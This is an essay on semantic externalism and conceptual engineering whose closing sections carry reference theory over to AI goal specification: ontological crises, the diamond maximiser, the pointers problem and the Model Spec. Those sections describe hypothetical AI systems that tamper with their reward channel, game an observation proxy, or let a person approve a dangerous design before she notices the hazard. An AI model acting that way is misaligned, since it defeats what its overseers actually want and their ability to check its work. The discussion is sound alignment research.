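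Devitt and Sterelny's answer causes trouble for Haslanger, who turned to externalism so that the nature of the paradigm cases could overrule speakers' descriptions. If nearly everyone whom speakers would point to as a woman is both female and socially subordinate, the paradigm cases fit both kinds, and speakers' descriptions have to determine which one "woman" refers to. Most speakers probably describe women in biological terms. Koch (2018), in *The Externalist Challenge to Conceptual Engineering*, applies the answer to this case. He says that people would have to come to associate social descriptions with "woman" to make it apply to Haslanger's social kind. That would change the word's intension rather than reveal what it already meant.

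### Jade, whales and heavy water

Joseph LaPorte argues in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004) that past use also left open what many scientific words referred to, even though these are supposed to be the easy cases for externalists. Externalists typically say that scientists discovered the essence of a kind and corrected earlier usage. LaPorte thinks that in many of these cases scientists instead made a vague word more precise, and so changed its meaning.

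LaPorte's best-known example is jade. Chinese carvers worked for thousands of years with nephrite, a silicate of calcium and magnesium. In the eighteenth century, large amounts of jadeite, a silicate of sodium and aluminium, began to arrive from Burma. The two minerals look alike and both carve well, so this was close to a real Twin Earth. If "jade" had always referred to whatever shared the nature of the old samples, people should have said that the new stone was not jade. On his account, they could tell that it was different and came to call it jade anyway. They could also have refused to, and their earlier usage would not have made either choice a mistake.

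An externalist may reply that "jade" always referred to a type of ornamental stone, so jadeite was jade before any carver saw it. But that reading is attractive mainly because we know that the carvers went on to call jadeite "jade". If they had rejected it as an imitation, we could just as easily say that the word had always meant nephrite.

LaPorte makes the same point about whales, and Carnap also used whales to argue that redefining "fish" changed a rule of language. An 1818 trial in New York gives both some support. The jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil, which the law required an inspector to check. The naturalist Samuel Mitchill testified that a whale was no more a fish than a man is, but the jury found that whale oil was fish oil. The jurors were interpreting a statute about barrels of oil, so their verdict is limited evidence about the everyday word. But they had heard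 the anatomy from an expert and, unlike the prospector who hears the assayer's report on his nugget, did not treat it as a correction.

Even the past use of "water" left open whether the word applied to heavy water. In the early 1930s, chemists discovered deuterium, a form of hydrogen with a neutron as well as a proton in its nucleus. Deuterium and oxygen form heavy water, which looks like ordinary water but is about 11 per cent denser, freezes at nearly 4 °C and kills mice if it replaces enough of the water in their bodies. Chemists count it as water because they classify hydrogen by its single proton and ignore the neutrons. A community of physiologists might have classified it differently.

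Putnam's speakers in 1750 used "water" for whatever shared the nature of their samples, but at least two natures fit that description. One was being an oxide of any isotope of hydrogen, and the other was being an oxide of the light isotope, which made up almost all of every sample. Chemists had good reasons to prefer the first, since the number of protons explains most of how an element reacts. Whether those reasons had already settled what the word meant in 1750 depends on the theory of reference.

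### Newton's two masses

Hartry Field published the most precise treatment of such a case in 1973, in "Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference". Relativity theory has two quantities that might be what Newton called mass. Rest mass, m₀, is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass, m, grows with a body's speed v according to the formula

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is 1.25 times the rest mass. At the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, about 30 kilometres a second, the two differ by only five parts in a billion. Newton had no reason to distinguish them, and he made some claims that fit only one and some that fit only the other.

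| What a Newtonian says | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True |
| Mass is the same for every observer | True | False |
| Both of the above | False | False |
| Making the same change to two bodies' velocity takes more force for the one with more mass | True | True |

Field saw no fact that would make one column correct and the other wrong. He concluded that Newton's "mass" partially denoted each quantity, and his theory implies the same about the druids' word "ave". So the last sentence in the table is true because it is true on both readings, the third is false because it is false on both, and the first two have no truth value. When physicists later restricted "mass" to one quantity, they narrowed what it partially denoted, which Field called a denotational refinement.

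Someone who thinks Newton's "mass" referred to rest mass can object that relativity also has a four-dimensional momentum, which equals rest mass times a four-dimensional velocity. If the first claim in the table is about that momentum, rest mass satisfies both claims. But Newton measured velocity in three dimensions, and reading four-dimensional momentum into his words assumes that he was already talking about whatever makes the best modern sense of them. That assumption is itself a theory of reference, of the kind Field's example was meant to test.

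Mamin used mass as his model of two concepts that share a referent. On Field's account, the example supports only the weaker claim that physicists now use "mass" for one of the two things Newton's word partly referred to. His account also implies that Newton was neither right nor wrong in saying that mass is the same for every observer, whereas Mamin needs earlier speakers to have been wrong about marriage.

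### Asking people about Twin Earth

Externalists usually support their view with their own verdicts about imaginary cases, but over the past few decades psychologists and philosophers have asked other people about similar cases. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference*, argue that a word for a natural kind can refer through its causal history in one conversation and through a description in another. One of their examples is the catoblepas, a beast that old natural histories described as having a head too heavy to lift. In the story, these accounts grew out of sightings of wildebeest. If the word refers through its history, catoblepas are wildebeest and still live in Africa, but if it refers to whatever fits the description, they never existed.

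In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe tested the standard verdict on Twin Earth more directly. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Some of them read about a substance or animal that had all the visible properties of gold, tigers or water but a different inner structure, and then chose one of three statements about it.

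| | In one sense it is, but in another it is not | It is | It is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

Only a minority agreed with Putnam that the thing is simply not a member of the kind. When it also looked different from the familiar kind, between 69 and 81 per cent agreed with him. In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the first statement separately on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who read about lookalikes gave an average of 4.73 to the claim that there is a sense in which the thing belongs to the kind, and 4.39 to the claim that there is a sense in which it does not. Both averages are only a little above the midpoint of 4, so agreement was mild.

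The setting also affected the answers. Another 456 people read about a lookalike of gold, tigers or water and rated how far they agreed that it belonged to the kind. One group also read about a town's rule that mentioned the kind, another read about a university's rule, and a third read about no rule. People agreed more strongly that the liquid was water when a town restricted home pools of water than when a university had to supply water for a science examination, and ratings without a rule fell in between. Tobia and colleagues found the same pattern with a fast-growing, genetically modified salmon, among 150 people online and 193 graduate students recruited through departments at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, so careless reading is unlikely to explain the effect.

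The simplest explanation is that such words have two senses, but Tobia and colleagues do not claim to have proved it. They note that someone who agrees that a man of five feet eleven is tall in one sense and not in another may only mean that he is a borderline case. In an earlier experiment (2009), Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja let people answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", and only 17 per cent did. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) tested 600 people with three types of question and did not find what the two-sense view predicts. The answers fitted the view that a sample's underlying nature alone decides whether it belongs to a natural kind. Yet *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019) had concluded from three experiments that ordinary speakers give weight to both appearance and underlying nature.

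Michael Devitt, one of the main defenders of causal theories, hoped a better method would vindicate them. Asking people what a word refers to tests their opinions about reference, so Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, had people use the word instead. They told 80 people a version of the catoblepas story and asked what textbooks should say about the animal. Of the 53 clear answers, 30 treated catoblepas as real animals that had been misdescribed and 23 treated them as nonexistent, a split no better than chance.

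Devitt and Porter's next results conflicted. When people judged a single statement, 34 of 38 agreed that catoblepas were real animals that writers had falsely described, but 33 of 40 in another group agreed that catoblepas did not really exist. Of 62 people who judged both statements one after the other, 31 contradicted themselves. Devitt and Porter suspect that the test was faulty, because people had only just met the word, in an odd story, and may not have been competent to use it. They also conclude that no single theory is likely to fit all words for natural kinds, and that some refer through descriptions, some through causal history and some through both.

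That criticism does not apply to an ordinary word for real liquids. In a 1994 study that Tobia and colleagues cite, Barbara Malt found that Americans thought tea contained more H₂O than salt water (91 per cent against 83), although they call only salt water a kind of water. Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, repeated and extended her work in five experiments with 276 Italian laypeople and 277 Italian chemists. In both groups, the liquids that people rated as more important in human life were also the ones they rated as more typical examples of water (correlations of 0.87 for laypeople and 0.80 for chemists). Estimates of a liquid's H₂O content did not reliably correlate with typicality in either group, though they slightly improved predictions of typicality for chemists. Chemists were also more willing than laypeople to say that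 something they called a type of water was "only partly water".

Typicality is a poor guide to what a word refers to, however. As Tobia and colleagues mention, seven seems a more typical prime than two, but both are prime. The difference between chemists and non-chemists matters more, because if they apply "water" by somewhat different standards, either one group defers to the other or the word has no single standard. Mazzuca and colleagues also report an earlier study by Edouard Machery and others in ten countries, in which people in India and Indonesia were less inclined than Americans to treat hidden chemical structure as what makes something water. People with more education were more inclined to do so.

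### What such judgements can show

Externalists reply to all these results that knowing how to use a word does not make someone an authority on what it refers to, just as knowing how to digest food does not make someone a physiologist. Martí adds that people's answers to a short story are initial reactions, and that philosophers still have to work out what to do with them. The tests themselves may also be flawed. In *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, Toorman and Haukioja ran experiments on stories modelled on Kripke's Gödel case, which researchers had long used to study proper names, and concluded that people's answers had never reflected what the researchers wanted to measure.

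But externalists can't dismiss ordinary judgements altogether, because the case for externalism began with judgements about Twin Earth. If most people don't share those judgements, a philosopher who says "we would all agree that it isn't water" is wrong about what people think. Mallon, Machery and colleagues also argue that variation in such judgements undermines "arguments from reference", in which a philosopher assumes a theory of reference and uses it to draw conclusions about another subject, such as race. Haslanger's argument that "woman" refers to a social position is of this type.

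The experiments are weaker evidence of what a word referred to in the past. At best they show how people are now disposed to apply "water", and a carver or a judge two centuries ago may have had different dispositions. They also mostly concern liquids, metals and animals, and they don't show that people would let a sociologist overrule their verdict on who is a parent in the way that some would let a chemist overrule their verdict on a glass of water. But the results about settings suggest caution. If one person applies "salmon" by one standard in a market and by another in a laboratory, the question of which kind the word referred to in 1900 may have no answer apart from the purposes people had when they used it.

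### Words that drift to a new referent

The theories so far explain how a word gets a referent, but a word can also change its referent. Gareth Evans pointed this out in 1973 with the name "Madagascar", which once referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo picked it up, misunderstood it and used it for the island. He meant to use the name as other people did, so on Kripke's account he should have been referring to the mainland. Evans proposed instead that a speaker refers to the main source of the information she associates with a name. Europeans came to associate the name with information about the island, so the island became its referent.

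Koch uses this idea to answer what he calls the externalist challenge to conceptual engineering, which he states as an argument:

1. Semantic externalism is true of many words, including those that conceptual engineers typically want to change.
2. If externalism is true of a word, we cannot control what it means.
3. If we cannot control what a word means, conceptual engineering is not applicable to it.
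4. So conceptual engineering is not applicable to many of the words that engineers care about.

Cappelen accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. Koch rejects the second, using the example of Mary, a traveller who lands on Twin Earth in 1750 and calls the liquid in a lake, XYZ, "water". She is wrong, because her word still refers to H₂O. But she settles there, and drinks XYZ and talks about it with her friends until she is old. By then, Koch thinks, her word refers to XYZ, though she never noticed any change. On Devitt's version of the causal theory, reference comes in degrees, so halfway through her life Mary's word might refer partly to each liquid. Koch and Wiegmann later ran two experiments on such stories, reported in *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, and people's answers indicated that "water" and "salt" do switch reference after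 constant misapplication.

No single person can change a word's meaning by deciding to. But a community can change it over the years if enough people use the word in the new way, just as a community can cut its carbon emissions. Koch calls this collective long-range control and thinks it is all the control conceptual engineers need.

This defends conceptual engineering well but does so poorly for the reference-preserving reply. If long practice can move a word to a new referent, then continuous use of "marriage" since 1900 is no evidence that its referent stayed the same. Opponents of same-sex marriage might have been right about what the word referred to at the time, and reformers might have changed its referent. Koch does say that on Evans's theory people can change their beliefs about women while "woman" keeps its referent, because the same people are still the source of their information.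 That would be a reference-preserving revision, but it brings back the qua problem, since those people are a source of information about both females and a social group.

### The most natural kind nearby

David Lewis suggested in the 1980s that when several kinds fit people's usage of a word about equally well, the word refers to the most natural of them. Some kinds are more natural than others because their members resemble one another in ways that matter for explanation. "Green", for example, refers to green things and not to things that are green until the year 3000 and blue afterwards, although all our past usage fits both.

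A theory of this type can support surprising revisions. In "What Good Are Counterexamples?" (2003), Brian Weatherson argued that knowledge might be justified true belief after all. The stopped-clock case counts against this, but justified true belief may be so much more natural than its complicated rivals that "knowledge" refers to it anyway. If so, an engineer accused of changing the subject by defining knowledge this way would have been describing what philosophers were asking about.

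Lewis's theory depends on ranking kinds by how natural they are, which can be hard in biology. Many biologists now group animals strictly by ancestry. A lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon, so the smallest ancestry-based group that includes both lungfish and salmon also includes cows, whales and humans. If groups based on ancestry are the most natural kinds, a defender of Lewis's view may have to say that whales and humans were always fish. If she prefers the zoologists' older group of cold-blooded animals with gills, she is ranking kinds by anatomy instead. Jade is also a problem, because "jade" now refers to both nephrite and jadeite, even though nephrite alone is a more natural kind than the two together.

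*From naturalness to materiality* reports that philosophers widely recognise that scientists classify partly according to their aims, and that many scientific kinds have no hidden structure that marks their boundaries. If so, "the most natural kind" is short for "the most natural kind for some purpose". This need not be a problem for "gold", because so many purposes favour the same kind. But, as Díaz-León's defence of Haslanger implies, feminists and biologists may rank the candidates for "woman" differently, and they cannot use a ranking that depends on purposes to decide whose purposes count.

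### Making best sense of a practice

Laura and François Schroeter, whose theory Haslanger borrows, include speakers' purposes in their account of reference from the start. They begin with the fact that people take one another to be talking about the same thing. When two strangers argue about water, neither first checks that the other associates the same description with the word. Both treat their beliefs as part of a common inquiry inherited from earlier speakers. On the Schroeters' theory, the word refers to whatever makes best sense of this practice, including the examples people agree on, what they believe about them and why they cared enough to have a word for them.

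This explains why samples decide in some cases and descriptions in others. People have long relied on gold to behave the same way wherever they find it, so it makes sense to interpret them as talking about a metal and as being mistaken when they called pyrite gold. Gardeners call plants weeds because the plants are in the way, so it would make no sense for a botanist to correct them. It also gives Haslanger a way to argue for a revised analysis, by appealing to what people were trying to do with "marriage" as well as to which couples they called married.

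It is less clear that the theory picks out a single referent. The carvers' practice with jade made sense whether or not "jade" covered jadeite. A conservative and a liberal who study the same history of marriage may disagree about which of its purposes was central, each thinking that her own interpretation makes best sense of that history. The Schroeters can answer that one of them is wrong. But if they decide which by asking which purposes are morally better, a critic may suspect that they have found what "marriage" should refer to rather than what it did refer to.

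In *Fixing Language*, Cappelen argued that the processes by which words get and change their reference are inscrutable. Nobody knows all the relevant facts, which include long-forgotten namings and billions of conversations, or the rule by which those facts determine a meaning. The Schroeters replied in "Inscrutability and Its Discontents" that this should not trouble engineers if it means only that we don't know exactly where a word's boundaries lie, and that it is false if it means we have no idea what our words refer to. Any one of our beliefs about salmon could be mistaken, but it doesn't follow that all of them could be mistaken at once. The Schroeters also argued that we ascribe reference partly to explain what people do and to assess whether they are being reasonable, so reference would lose its point if it were independent of everything speakers believe.

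Cappelen denies that he ever meant the second claim. We know exactly what "salmon" refers to, he says, because we know that it refers to all and only salmon. He does think a speaker can be wrong about everything else. Someone who overhears "Nancy" and takes it for a person's name may be referring to a mathematical object she has never heard of. He also insists that we can assess our concepts and design better ones, and that the only part of conceptual engineering we can't reliably control is getting a whole language to adopt them. He thinks English would collapse if it were easy to change.

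The Schroeters have the better argument about "salmon", where people share many true beliefs besides the trivial one. But the reference-preserving reply needs more than Cappelen says we have. Both sides in the dispute about marriage know the trivial truth that "marriage" refers to marriages, which does not help them decide whether in 1900 it referred to a union that two men could form. That depends on where the boundary of marriage lies, and people may not know this on the Schroeters' weaker reading of inscrutability. The Schroeters think such ignorance is harmless to engineers, but it is not harmless to an engineer who wants to say that earlier speakers put the boundary in the wrong place.

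### Whether social kinds are definite enough

A prior question for words like "race" is whether they refer to social kinds at all. Mallon (2017), in *Social Construction and Achieving Reference*, points out that social constructionists typically hold both that such words refer to categories which our own practices sustain and that most people wrongly take those categories to be natural. He thinks it is far from clear that these views are consistent. Haslanger replied to error theorists that speakers can be wrong about the nature of what they refer to, as anyone who took whales for fish was. But whales and fish are both animals, and a mistake about what sort of animal something is may be less likely to prevent reference than a mistake about whether nature or society made it.

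Suppose that social words do refer to social kinds. Some, such as "senator" and "legal tender", have very definite referents because written rules define them, but those rules leave little for anyone to discover. There is more to discover about money. Economists have taught people surprising things about it, for instance that banks create most of it by lending, but they have not discovered exactly what counts as money. Central banks publish several measures of the money supply, some of which include certain savings accounts while others exclude them, and economists choose the measure that suits their question. So people can all be mistaken about how money works even if there is no fact about whether borderline cases like these accounts are money.

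The disputes that matter to conceptual engineers are mostly about boundaries of this type, and Field's account of "mass" applies to them if earlier usage left them open. Suppose that in 1900 "marriage" partially denoted both a union that only a man and a woman can form and a union that any two adults can form. Then "Queen Victoria was married" was true because it was true on both readings. "Two men cannot marry" was true on the first reading and false on the second, so it was neither true nor false. When legislators and the public later settled on the second reading, they refined the word as physicists refined "mass".

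On this view, the critic is wrong that the reformers changed the subject altogether, because they kept one of the things people had been talking about. But the reformers cannot say that their opponents in 1900 were mistaken unless, like Ball and Jackman, they let later usage determine what the word meant earlier. Even this partial continuity disappears if earlier usage had already excluded the wider reading, which is possible given how firmly people believed that marriage joined a man and a woman.

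The same result would be much harder to accept for "rape". If it was unsettled whether the word referred to all sex without consent or only to such sex outside marriage, the judge who said that no husband could rape his wife said nothing false. A defender who wants to say he was wrong has to show that the word's reference was already settled on this point. Hale's argument from a wife's supposed consent is some evidence that it was. The record of how people used "woman" contains no comparable argument that would make sense only if they had been tracking a social position.

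## AI goals as descriptions and as pointers to things in the world

People who revise their account of marriage or fish can argue afterwards about whether they are still discussing the same thing, but someone who gives an AI system a goal has to deal with that question in advance. She states the goal in terms of the system's current model of the world, and those terms may not appear in a better model that the system adopts later.

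De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis, because AI researchers use "ontology" for the states and objects in a model. He imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer basic and may not appear in the model at all, so it is unclear which states the agent should prefer.

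Physicists went through the same change and kept measuring temperature. A semantic externalist will say that "temperature" always referred to a property of things in the world, which physicists came to describe better. Whether an AI system could do the same depends on the type of goal it has. A description goal is a set of conditions that an outcome must satisfy. A pointer goal is directed at whatever a word, sample or person's concern refers to, even if current descriptions of it are wrong.

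A programmer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the system's inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has a goal of this kind. It tries to maximise the numbers that arrive on its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build a system care about what it does to the world. The reward is only a proxy for that, and the system may find a way to tamper with it.

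### The diamond maximiser

A standard example is a machine that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website about mathematics and AI, uses diamond because it seems easy to define: the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. If nobody can reliably give a machine this goal, there is little hope of giving it a goal about happiness.

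Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the machine's model, a carbon atom is a basic object with the label 6 and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers write a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, by counting the 6-objects bonded to exactly four other 6-objects. Then the machine receives the results of experiments in nuclear physics.

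If the machine can only consider universes made of classical atoms, it has to explain the results with one of those. According to Arbital, the simplest one that fits would contain an enormous computer that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls what the machine sees through its webcam. The machine would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary world around that computer, and it is hard to predict what it would do in our world.

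If the machine can adopt the nuclear model but keeps its old utility function, it does no better. The new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no 6-objects, so the count is zero for every outcome and the machine has no reason to prefer a world full of diamonds to one without any. In either case the machine cares only about diamonds made of indivisible carbon, which don't exist. The same problem arises in Sawyer's example of the word "whale", where people described whales as a sort of fish and nothing satisfied the description.

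A pointer goal would direct the machine at the stuff in certain samples, whatever that turns out to be. The machine would treat its account of carbon as a hypothesis. When it learned about nuclei, it would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus of six protons with electrons around it, and go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and describes it as an open problem, with no candidate formula. One suggestion is to give the machine a model of what causes what, and to identify diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. This resembles Putnam's account of "water", with pictures in place of samples. The machine must aim at the cause, because if it aimed at the pictures, it could meet its goal by holding some in front of its own webcam.

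Description goals can survive some changes of this sort. Arbital also describes a program that searches each new model for anything with the structure of diamond, such as units made of six of one smaller thing and six of another, each bonded to four similar units in a tetrahedron. The search works as long as the description is true of diamonds. If the samples turned out to have an unexpected structure, the search would lead the machine to make something else, whereas a pointer goal would still lead it to make what was in the samples.

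Rebinding also raises questions that did not arise under the old goal. Once the machine learns about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon. Chemists made a similar decision about heavy water. Arbital compares this to how we think about chimpanzees. People used to care about whole human minds, and then learned that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. Even a complete list of the parts would not settle how much we should care about chimpanzees, because that is partly a question about values. So a pointer goal keeps the machine from caring about nothing, but does not solve the qua problem.

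One commenter on the Arbital article argues that the crisis is an artefact of the example. Nobody would teach a useful system what a programmer is by matching the noun to part of a fixed model. The system would learn what the word refers to from experience, and would revise its beliefs about programmers as its beliefs about physics changed. This seems right about learning. Today's language models learn "carbon" from how people use the word, in textbooks of many periods, and a new theory of quarks would hardly stop them from recognising what it refers to. But the commenter agrees that giving a system goals about things in the world is a real problem, and knowing what "carbon" refers to does not solve it.

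### Carrying a goal from one model to another

De Blanc proposed a procedure for translating a goal automatically. He keeps the old utility function, U, and looks for a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. The map may be uncertain. For each new state s, it gives a probability φ(t|s) to each old state t, and these probabilities add up to 1. The value of the new state is then the average

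V(s) = Σₜ φ(t|s) × U(t).

Suppose the old utility function gives 1 to states where the goal is met and 0 to all others. A new state that maps to "goal met" with probability 0.5 then has a utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

The difficult part is choosing the map. De Blanc wants it to depend only on how the two models work and not on what anyone has called their states. He therefore adds a second map that leads back from the old model to the new one, and scores each pair of maps by how well either model can stand in for the other:

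1. Translate a new state into the old model, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate the prediction back. Compare this with what the new model predicts directly.
2. Do the same in the opposite direction.
3. Compare what the two models predict the agent's sensors will register in corresponding states.

He measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and chooses the pair of maps with the smallest total divergence.

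De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. A program started from random maps and improved them step by step, and the table gives the best map from ten runs. The third column gives the values for the agent's own goal. To show the averaging, the last column gives the values the same map would produce if the agent had wanted to stand on the second of the four squares.

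| Square in the new model | Square in the old model | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Under the original goal, the agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. Under the other goal, the new middle square is worth about half as much as the square beside it.

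That half is hard to interpret. If a coin has landed under a cup, a probability of one half reflects ignorance of a fact that lifting the cup will reveal. But there may be no fact about whether the middle square is "really" old square 2 or old square 3. Field faced a similar choice with Newton's "mass" and decided that some of Newton's sentences were neither true nor false. De Blanc's procedure, by contrast, always produces a number, and an agent will act on it. Suppose the map gives carbon-14 diamonds half the value of ordinary ones, and the machine can make three of them with the resources needed for one ordinary diamond. It will then make only carbon-14 diamonds, which are radioactive, even if the people who wanted diamonds would have refused them. For this reason, Arbital recommends that a system faced with several possible matches ask its programmers instead of pursuing a mixture. Even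 that may not avoid the problem, because the system has to find its programmers in the new model, and its old model may have defined them as things made of indivisible atoms.

The procedure also cannot return the result that nothing in the world matches the goal. The probabilities for each new state add up to 1, so every new state must correspond to an old state or a mixture of old states. If an agent whose goal is to collect phlogiston learns modern chemistry, the best available map will still match its new states to old ones, some of which contain phlogiston, and the agent will try to collect whatever the map treats as phlogiston. A large mismatch between the models could serve as a warning, but someone would have to set the threshold.

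De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and the computation becomes impractical when there are many. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. His agent's goal is something between a description and a pointer. The agent can adopt a better model without losing its goal, but the old model still determines what is valuable, and the procedure compares the two models with each other rather than with the thing the programmers cared about.

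### What people value in their own models

De Blanc's crisis occurs when one agent changes its mind. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in 2020 that the same difficulty arises between a person and an AI system meant to help her. He called it the pointers problem, a name he borrowed from his colleague Abram Demski.

Wentworth represents the person in an idealised way. She has a model of what causes what, with a large set of variables X, and a utility function u that depends on some of them. She chooses the action a that maximises

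E[u(X) | do(a)],

which is the value she expects, according to her model, if she does a. Most of the variables that matter to her are latent variables, which she infers and never observes directly. Her eyes register light, and from that she infers that there are trees, cars and other people with feelings.

She also cares about those things themselves, not her estimates of them. Someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago may hope that he is alive and happy, although she doesn't expect to find out. She may care about the happiness of people she will never meet or even think about.

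An AI system can easily miss this. Suppose it tries to learn what she values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one of these worlds, a genocide is under way in a country that gets little attention. None of the pictures shows it, so she ranks that world equal to a similar one without the genocide. She ranks a few other worlds near the bottom because their pictures include news reports of mass graves. She wants the worlds to be good, but her rankings reflect only how good they look to her, so the system may conclude that she dislikes mass graves in the news and favour worlds where the killers hide their crimes.

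The system could instead ask her to rank the actions it might take. But for this to work, she would need an accurate model of the world that includes actions she may not understand, and enough time and brainpower to trace the effects of each action.

Watching what she does will not reveal the difference either. Any utility function over latent variables can be turned into a second one that depends only on her observations and actions, by using her own beliefs to average out everything she cannot observe. An agent who maximises the second function will make exactly the same choices, so the system cannot tell from her choices whether she cares about her friend's happiness or about the signs of it. The records of how people used "gold" and "weed" left a similar question open, and seeing how people reacted when they learned that they were wrong helped there. The same test could help here. After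 giving up her old model altogether, a person who cared about her friend would work out afresh what makes him happy, while a person with the second utility function would go on valuing the old signs.

Unlike in the cases so far, some latent variables in a person's model don't correspond to anything. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. She doesn't merely want to believe that they are happy, but if there are no ghosts, it is hard to say what would satisfy her. The system seems to have two options, both bad. It can use her model and make poor predictions wherever that model is wrong, or it can use its own, better model, which may not contain the variables her values depend on. The pointers problem is to find out which things in the world, if any, those variables correspond to.

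Error theorists about race think that "race", like "ghost", refers to nothing, and a reference-preserving reply has to rule this out before it can say what the word has referred to all along. The ghost case may pose no problem for an AI system. A reader of Wentworth's post replied that people can want ghosts to be happy if there are any, in which case a system that knows there are none has nothing to do. In a harder case from the same discussion, people justify almost everything they do by saying that it keeps their dead ancestors happy, and then learn that the ancestors are not around to be happy or sad. They might give up their customs, or they might decide that the point had always been to honour the dead, and it would be rash for a system to decide this for them.

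Demski concluded that designers should not impose a general method of matching one model to another. People have preferences about how their values should be carried into a new picture of the world, so a system should learn how they would want this done on reflection. Wentworth agreed about the cases where no match exists, but thought that a general method could probably find the match in most others and report an error when it failed. Their disagreement resembles the one between Ball and Sawyer. Demski, like Ball, gives a role to what people would accept on reflection. Wentworth's method, like Sawyer's account of concepts, assumes there is something to find, which people could be wrong about however long they reflected.

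### Understanding a goal and having it

Another reply to Wentworth's post objected that he had treated two problems as one. If you met an alien and talked about human happiness until you both meant exactly the same thing by it, the alien might still not care whether any human is happy. The remaining problem would be the alien's motives, since you would already agree on what "happiness" refers to. On this view, the pointers problem should cover only reference, and getting a system to care about the referent is a separate motivation problem.

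Wentworth answered that even if a system has the right concept somewhere inside it, the designers still have to be able to pick out that concept and direct the system's training at it. Suppose they train a system to make a person press a button as often as possible, and she promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power plant. The system may have an accurate concept of what she wants, but its training gives it no reason to avoid a design with a dangerous side effect, as long as she won't notice the danger until after she has pressed the button.

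The objector also worried that, on Wentworth's account, the pointer would be different for every system. An alien that already obeyed every command it understood would need only a precise sentence. One that learned only from rewards would need well-chosen examples, and another might need surgery on particular neurons. Wentworth thought these cases shared an important requirement, that the sentence, examples or surgery pick out what the person wants and nothing else. He used the name "pointers problem" only for that requirement.

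The objector's distinction is worth keeping, partly because progress on the two problems has been uneven. A robot that runs on a language model can usually work out which butter someone means by "pass the butter" without a mathematical theory of reference. Understanding is still imperfect in less familiar cases. Another commenter, who disagreed with the objector, pointed out that a system's concept of a fusion plant might be excellent physics but omit the safety features that people take for granted. But in Wentworth's button example, the system is assumed to understand perfectly and still does the wrong thing.

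The motivation problem has no counterpart in the philosophical dispute. If Haslanger or Sawyer is right about what "marriage" refers to, people on both sides have been talking about that thing whether or not they care about it. But an engineer who wants a pointer goal needs both an account of reference and a way to make the system pursue what the account picks out.

### Instructions as evidence of what people want

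The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has some features of a pointer goal. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight, and should treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what that is. Instructions are then evidence of what people value, and can be misleading.

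Suppose Burge's patient asks GPT for exercises to treat the arthritis in his thigh. If the model took his words as a description of its goal, it would look for treatments for a condition that cannot exist. If it took them as evidence of what he is concerned about, it would tell him that arthritis affects only joints and help him find out why his thigh hurts.

Other changes to the Spec fit this reading. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that a new subsection explains how the model should use earlier conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. The model may argue for one side of a question if a user explicitly asks it to, but it should not infer such a request from what it thinks the user would like to hear. That default guards against a mistake like the one with the pictures, where the system learned what looked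 good to the person rather than what she cared about.

But the Spec also limits how far a model may follow a person's concern beyond her words. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI rejects purely literal obedience and then warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For example, if a user is about to send an angry email, GPT can point out that she may regret it and help her think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will decide as a decision she has already made. On Mowshowitz's summary, the model should warn people when they are making a mistake but leave the decision to them.

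OpenAI's limit is sensible for a system that might be wrong about people, but it makes the model's goal depend partly on what the person decides. A model with a pure pointer goal, such as the user's health, would have reason to override her whenever it knew more about her health than she did. The limit also gives forecasts less weight than Ball's theory seems to, since on that theory a reliable forecast of what people will reasonably come to accept looks like evidence of what their words already mean.

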